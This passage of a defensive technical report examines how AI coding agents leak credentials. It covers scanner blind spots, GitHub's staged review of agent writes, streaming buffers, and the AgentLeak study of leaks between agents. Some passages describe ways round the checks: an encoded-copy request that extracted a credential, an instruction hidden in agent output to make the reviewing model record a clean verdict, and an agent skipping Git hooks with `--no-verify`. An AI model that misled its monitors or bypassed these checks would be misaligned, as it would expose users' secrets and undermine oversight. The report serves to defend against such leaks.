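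The large counts of leaked credentials offer less support than they seem to. GitGuardian can count only the credentials its scanner recognises, so its totals leave out any that leaked in a form it missed. The skills study is better evidence on causes because it started from faulty tools rather than a scanner's alarms. But it counted skills, not leaks, and one malicious skill with many users could leak more than hundreds of careless ones. The reply also doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the credential's form. In Anthropic's February exercise, whoever wrote the prompt did this by asking for an encoded copy.

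A credential can also change by accident, as when a program rewrites special characters, a log cuts off a long line or a model repeats only part of a connection string. Chen and colleagues point out that existing detectors look for credentials written into source code. They were not designed for credentials that a skill prints into the model's context or includes in plain-language instructions.

Scanners can miss a credential even when its form hasn't changed. Mishra generated credentials from the scanners' own rules, so each had a format the scanner should recognise, and placed them in 12 kinds of surroundings, such as a settings file, a web address or a function call. In ten of the 12, her scanner applied the right rule at least 99.7% of the time. But when a credential ended in a hyphen, the rate fell to 52%. About 1 in 64 keys to the email service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and her scanner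 missed all of these without warning.

Gitleaks had a different fault. The version Mishra tested missed six of the nine types of credential it otherwise detected when a character such as a comma or closing bracket came directly after the credential, which is common in code. This did not affect GitHub tokens like the shop's. TruffleHog had neither fault, but it recognised only six of the ten types in the test when each credential appeared by itself. It found more when several appeared in the same file.

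In Mishra's comparison, each scanner found either all or none of the samples of a given credential type, so her 400 samples amount to only ten independent observations. She therefore doesn't rank the three scanners. The faults are still well established, because she traced the one in Gitleaks to its published rules and the worst one to her own code.

Fixing a rule can create a new fault. Mishra's first correction found all the credentials that ended in a hyphen, but two of the corrected rules missed credentials immediately followed by a hyphen, which the old rules had found. She noticed only because she tested that case too. The shop's developer could run a smaller test of the same kind by putting made-up credentials into typical pull requests, error messages and log lines, and checking which ones the scanner reports.

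## Where is output held and checked before release, and what goes round the check?

A scanner can stop a leak only if something holds the text back until the scan finishes. In the shop example, the agent program posted the pull request as soon as the model had written it, so nothing could have searched the description for `heron-42-quarry` first. GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold output between writing and posting.

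### How GitHub holds an agent's writes

The agent can only read from GitHub, so it proposes a pull request by calling a tool, which adds a line describing the request to a file. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the tool reports success even though nothing has changed on GitHub yet. After the agent exits, separate jobs (parts of the workflow with their own permissions) check the file and carry out the requests they accept. Because the agent is no longer running, it can't try writing a credential differently to get it past the check.

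Suppose the shop's repair runs this way. Git ignores the `.env` file, so the repository doesn't contain it. The developer instead stores the connection string as a GitHub Actions secret and passes it to the test, although GitHub's design tries to keep secrets away from agents. The test fails as before, and the agent quotes the error message in its proposed pull request. GitHub describes what happens next:

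1. Still in the agent's job, a program looks up the secrets named in the workflow and searches the run's files for exact copies. It replaces each copy with its first three characters and some asterisks. This step runs even if an earlier one failed.
2. The job uploads the files as artifacts, GitHub's term for files saved from a run.
3. A second job downloads the artifacts and has a language model look for leaked credentials, injected instructions and malicious code.
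4. If the review lets the output through, a third job checks the proposal against fixed rules and opens the pull request.

The program in step 1 removes the connection string from the error message. It would miss the password if that were quoted on its own, leaving the language model in step 3 as the main remaining check.

| Stage | Method | Access to GitHub | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | Language model | Read-only | GitHub opens an issue reporting it, by default |
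| Removal of known secrets | Exact matching | Read-only | GitHub reports a redaction failure |
| AI review | Language model | No write access | All writes stop, or some go ahead with a warning |
| Final checks and writing | Fixed rules | Write access for the permitted operations | The job rejects the proposal |

GitHub describes the filtering, moderation and removal of secrets as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. A developer can therefore test these steps with a fake credential and rely on the result. The AI review may give a different result when it checks the same text again.

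The fixed rules first limit which operations the agent may propose and how many. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default is one pull request, one issue and one comment per run. If the agent proposes two pull requests when the limit is one, the job rejects both. These limits prevent a flood of spam but do little to protect a credential, because a single comment can hold 65,536 characters, enough for more than 1,600 GitHub tokens.

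Moderation removes dangerous HTML and replaces links to unapproved websites. The links matter because an image's address can contain a credential, which a reader's browser may then send to an attacker's server. GitHub's definition of this clean-up also includes credential patterns, but GitHub lists five stages, and none of them searches for credentials. The clean-up also leaves code blocks unchanged, and people usually paste error messages into them.

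The step that removes known secrets may also have a gap. GitHub states that the program scans all files in the run's folder, but the accompanying diagram lists only five file types. The `.patch` file, which contains the agent's code changes, is not one of them. If the diagram is right, a connection string that the agent wrote into a test file would reach the AI review.

Developers can add their own masking steps for other values. GitHub's example is a command that replaces `password123` with `REDACTED`. A developer who followed this example with a real password would put that password in the workflow file, and so in the repository.

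### What happens when the AI review finds something

The reviewing model normally comes from the same provider as the agent's model, but it has a different prompt and sees only the artifacts. It gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the three threats, with reasons. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a single yes stops every write from the run. The writes also stop if the review itself breaks down.

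The specification adds a more lenient warn mode, in which GitHub still publishes a flagged issue, comment or pull request, but with a caution notice and the label "agentic threat detected". GitHub turns a push to an existing pull request into a new pull request and cancels some other operations, such as merges. Publishing with a warning works for suspicious code because nobody has to merge it, but a password leaks as soon as GitHub publishes the text, and the label could help an attacker find it.

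In the detector that GitHub's *gh-aw-threat-detection* documents, the program that reads the verdict uses warn mode unless a setting is exactly `false`. In warn mode, output can also go ahead if the model never records a valid verdict. A developer who relies on the review to stop credentials should check the setting and test the review with an invented password.

An attacker may also be able to mislead the reviewing model, because it reads text that the attacker could have influenced. The model records its verdict by running a command, and the detector accepts the first valid verdict and stops the model. An attacker could therefore try to get a clean verdict recorded first by hiding an instruction in the agent's output. GitHub calls the detector's findings advisory and warns developers not to treat a "safe" result as a guarantee.

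The agent's job uploads its artifacts before the review begins, so if the review blocks a pull request because of a password, the password is still in the artifacts. People who can read the repository can normally download them, and for a public repository that can mean anyone with a GitHub account.

Someone with admin or maintain access can also override the review by replaying a blocked run's proposed writes, which GitHub then applies as if the original run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm, but whoever starts the replay should read the proposed writes first.

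### Chat replies, commits, logs and transcripts

Other release points give a scanner less time or less text to work with.

| Release point | What the scanner can examine | When it must decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | The text so far | While the model is writing | A credential can arrive in pieces |
| Commit and push | Every new commit | Before the push | Deleted text stays in the history |
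| Log | Often one line at a time | While the command runs | A private key covers many lines |
| Published transcript | The whole file | Any time before publication | It contains the output of every command |

A commit stays on the developer's computer until someone pushes it, which leaves time for a thorough scan. The scan has to cover every commit in the push, because if the agent writes the connection string into a test in one commit and removes it in the next, anyone who receives the history can still read the password. Developers often run these scans from a Git hook on their own computer, but the agent can skip the hook by adding `--no-verify` to the command. A check on the server that receives the push is harder to avoid.

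Logs usually appear while a job is still running. A program that masks secrets in them must know each secret before a command prints it, because otherwise people may read the secret before it is masked. Copies of logs can also expose secrets. When an agent's run fails, GitHub opens an issue that links to the run but leaves out the raw logs, because they may contain secrets. Anyone with access to the run's logs can still read them through the link.

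Transcripts of agent sessions contain much more than the agent's final answer. In the shop, the transcript would include the test's error message even if the pull request never mentioned it. But the developer can scan the whole file with no deadline, so there is time to use several scanners, decode any encoded passages and search for an exact list of credentials. The scan should cover the exported file rather than the session on the screen, because exporting can rewrite characters and add material that the user never saw.

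### When a credential arrives in two pieces

Chat programs usually stream a reply, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Suppose the shop's agent writes `Log in with heron-42-quarry today.` and the text arrives in two pieces, `Log in with heron-4` and `2-quarry today.` A scanner that searches each piece separately misses the password, and the reader sees all of it.

The scanner can prevent this by always holding back the end of the text. If the longest credential it looks for has L characters, an unfinished one can have at most L − 1 characters so far. Anything before the last L − 1 characters therefore belongs either to ordinary text or to a complete credential that the scanner has already found. The shop's password has 15 characters, so a scanner looking only for that password holds back 14:

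| Event | What the reader has | What the scanner holds |
|---|---|---|
| First piece arrives | `Log i` | `n with heron-4` |
| Second piece arrives | `Log in with [removed]` | ` today.` |
| Reply ends | `Log in with [removed] today.` | Nothing |

A classic GitHub token has 40 characters, so a scanner with a fixed buffer has to hold back at least the latest 39 characters of output. If it held back only 38, the first character of a token could reach the reader before the last one arrived. A much smaller buffer would release most of the token.

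If the model writes 200 characters a second, holding back 39 characters delays the text by about 0.2 seconds. The text stays that far behind until the reply ends, when the scanner releases the rest. A more selective scanner holds text only when the latest characters could be the start of a credential. If it looks only for tokens that begin with `ghp_`, it can release "The test passes" at once, but it has to hold the final `g` of "The test is failing" until the next character arrives.

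Other forms of the same credential need a larger buffer. In Base64, a 40-character token takes 56 characters, so the scanner has to hold back 55. A rule that also checks the character after a credential needs one more character. Holding back a typical private key, which is about 1,700 characters long, would delay the reply by more than eight seconds. But such keys usually start with a recognisable line, so the scanner can stop the reply there.

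Patterns without a maximum length are harder, because no fixed buffer is certain to hold the whole match. For example, the pattern GitHub recommends for its new `ghs_` tokens accepts 36 or more characters after the prefix. The scanner can still detect a match once the prefix and 36 permitted characters have arrived, then discard further characters until one appears that the pattern doesn't allow.

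Credentials are hardest to detect when the text that identifies them comes at the end. For example, `postgres://shop:` could be followed by the password of a user called "shop" or the port number of a server called "shop". A scanner checking for connection strings has to hold the text until it reaches the `@` that follows a password, or a character that rules one out. It can miss a long password if it limits the wait, but without a limit a long string can hold up the reply indefinitely.

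A language model used as a scanner may need even more text. If the agent writes `heron-42-quarry` and explains in the next sentence that this is the database password, the scanner has to hold the first sentence until it has read the second. The simplest solution is to hold the whole reply, but the user would then wait ten seconds for a 2,000-character reply generated at 200 characters a second.

Pull requests don't have this problem, because the agent program needs the complete request before it can send it. A scanner can therefore search the whole description at once.

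### Redact, block or ask a person

After a match, the system can redact the credential and release the rest, block the whole text, or send it to a person for review. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Redaction keeps most of the text useful, but a false alarm may remove something important, such as a commit identifier. In a code change, replacing a harmless string with asterisks can break the program. Redaction also leaves behind anything the match didn't cover. GitHub keeps the first three characters to help with debugging. For a classic GitHub token these are always `ghp`, which reveals nothing, but a masked copy of the shop's password would begin with `her`. In a chat, redaction can also confirm guesses, because a user could ask the model to write out every four-digit PIN and see which one is redacted.

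Blocking avoids partial leaks and makes somebody more likely to notice the problem. But a false alarm can block the whole task. With GitHub's strict response, one suspicious comment also stops the run's other writes, including a correct repair. If this happens often, developers may switch the check off, which takes one line of configuration. If a review always fails, GitHub's troubleshooting advice includes disabling it temporarily to test the workflow.

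A human reviewer may know things the scanner can't detect, such as whether a password belongs to a test database. But the reviewer may also see the credential, exposing it again, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them. It helps to show the reviewer where the match is, with most of the string masked. The reviewer also has to decide before the output is published. GitHub's threat detection can return a milder result, called a warning. It then opens the pull request and requires a person to review it before anyone merges it. As with warn mode, that review is too late for a credential, because opening the pull request has already published it.

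For the shop, blocking makes sense when the output contains an exact copy of a listed credential or a token with a valid checksum. These matches are rarely false alarms, and the developer needs to know about them. Redaction suits logs better, because stopping a job over one line would lose the information needed to fix the job. A person can review uncertain matches in a pull request.

### Why a caught credential still needs replacing

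Redaction changes only the copy about to be released. In the shop, the model's host already has the connection string, and session files and logs may contain it too.

Developers can choose a different provider for the AI review, but that company then receives a copy of any credentials the exact-match step missed.

A match on a real credential therefore shows that the credential was probably already in the agent's context. The developer should rotate it even if the scanner stopped the pull request and no outsider saw the text. The developer can't inspect or delete every copy, but a new password makes them all useless. Each extra copy adds only a small risk, and the model's host has no obvious reason to misuse a customer's password. Rotation might be unnecessary for an invented password to an empty test database.

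If the developer only replaced the password, the next failed test would expose the new one too, because the line that prints the connection string is still in the code. The developer should fix that line first, then create the new password, check that the shop works with it and cancel the old one. The database's login records may show whether anyone has used the old password.

### Messages between agents

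Some systems divide a task among several agents, and a scan of the final output doesn't cover the messages these agents send one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, February 2026) measures how much private data such messages contain. It covers private data in general, such as diagnoses and salaries, not only credentials.

The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and business. In each, a coordinating agent gave work to a second agent. A typical scenario contained 29 private facts, of which the task needed only three. If any of the others appeared in a message, the researchers counted it as a leak. They ran the scenarios on five models from 2024 and obtained 4,979 usable runs:

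| Where unneeded private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these places | 68.9% |
| Messages or memory, with a clean final output | 41.7% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues write that checking only the final output misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs that leaked something and still had a clean final output. Since 68.9% of runs leaked something, a final check would miss about 60% of the leaking runs (41.7 / 68.9).

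Messages between agents leaked information about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with one (66.3% to 70.6%). The agents passed on more of the task's background than their partners needed.

Dividing the work between two agents seemed to reduce leaks in the final output, from 43.2% of runs with a single agent to 27.2% with the pair on the same scenarios. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the pair also received more structured instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

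They also tested defences on a smaller set of scenarios. A filter on the final output, which doesn't see internal messages, cut leaks in that output from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. In a separate trial with 120 scenarios, the researchers applied similar filtering to messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data that the filter removed.

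These rates don't measure how often models leak credentials. The researchers classify 82% of the leaks as paraphrases, such as a message that a patient is being treated for diabetes. A paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis, but a thief needs the exact password to log in. The breakdown covers only 226 leaks, although more than 3,400 runs leaked, so it probably comes from a smaller sample. It includes only 18 cases in which a model repeated one of the researchers' unique markers word for word, which is the closest equivalent to leaking a token.

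Results also differed widely between models, with messages between agents leaking data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models are now about two years old, and current ones may do better or worse. A filter can't remove data from messages it never receives, and that finding should hold for longer than these rates.

### Is an internal message a leak?

El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing as a leak even if no outsider sees it. They base this on data minimisation, the privacy-law principle that each recipient should get only the data it needs. They distinguish this breach of policy from the risk it adds and from actual disclosure to someone with no right to the data. Their benchmark mainly measures policy breaches.

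Someone who runs both agents could object that nothing has leaked when the shop's coordinating agent passes the connection string to a helper on the same computer. If both agents use the same model provider, no new person or company receives it. Calling this a leak groups it with posting the password on GitHub, which is far more harmful.

The objection is weaker if the helper has different access. For example, the helper may use another company's model, keep a memory that other users' agents can read, or have permission to post comments. The message then gives the password to a new party or creates a new way for it to reach one. The message also creates another copy of the password, which an attacker who controls the helper could read.

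A sensible test for a credential leak is whether the message lets someone read or use the credential who couldn't before. If it does, the developer should rotate the credential. If it doesn't, the message still exposes the credential unnecessarily, and it would be better to send the helper only the cause of the error, which is that the time limit was too short.

### Requests made during the run

A check on an agent's final output misses data that the agent sends to outside tools. El Yagoubi and colleagues sampled 100 scenarios per model. Depending on the model, the requests to tools contained unneeded private data in 62% to 86% of scenarios, while the final outputs leaked almost nothing. If another company runs the tool, that company receives the data as soon as the agent makes the call.

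The same is true of any network request during the run, including a package download or a web search. GitHub's staged writes don't cover these requests because they hold only the changes the agent proposes through the special tools. A firewall doesn't help if it permits the site. If the shop's agent pasted the full error message into a web search, `heron-42-quarry` would reach the search company before the agent had proposed a pull request. A scanner would have to examine the search request before it left the sandbox.
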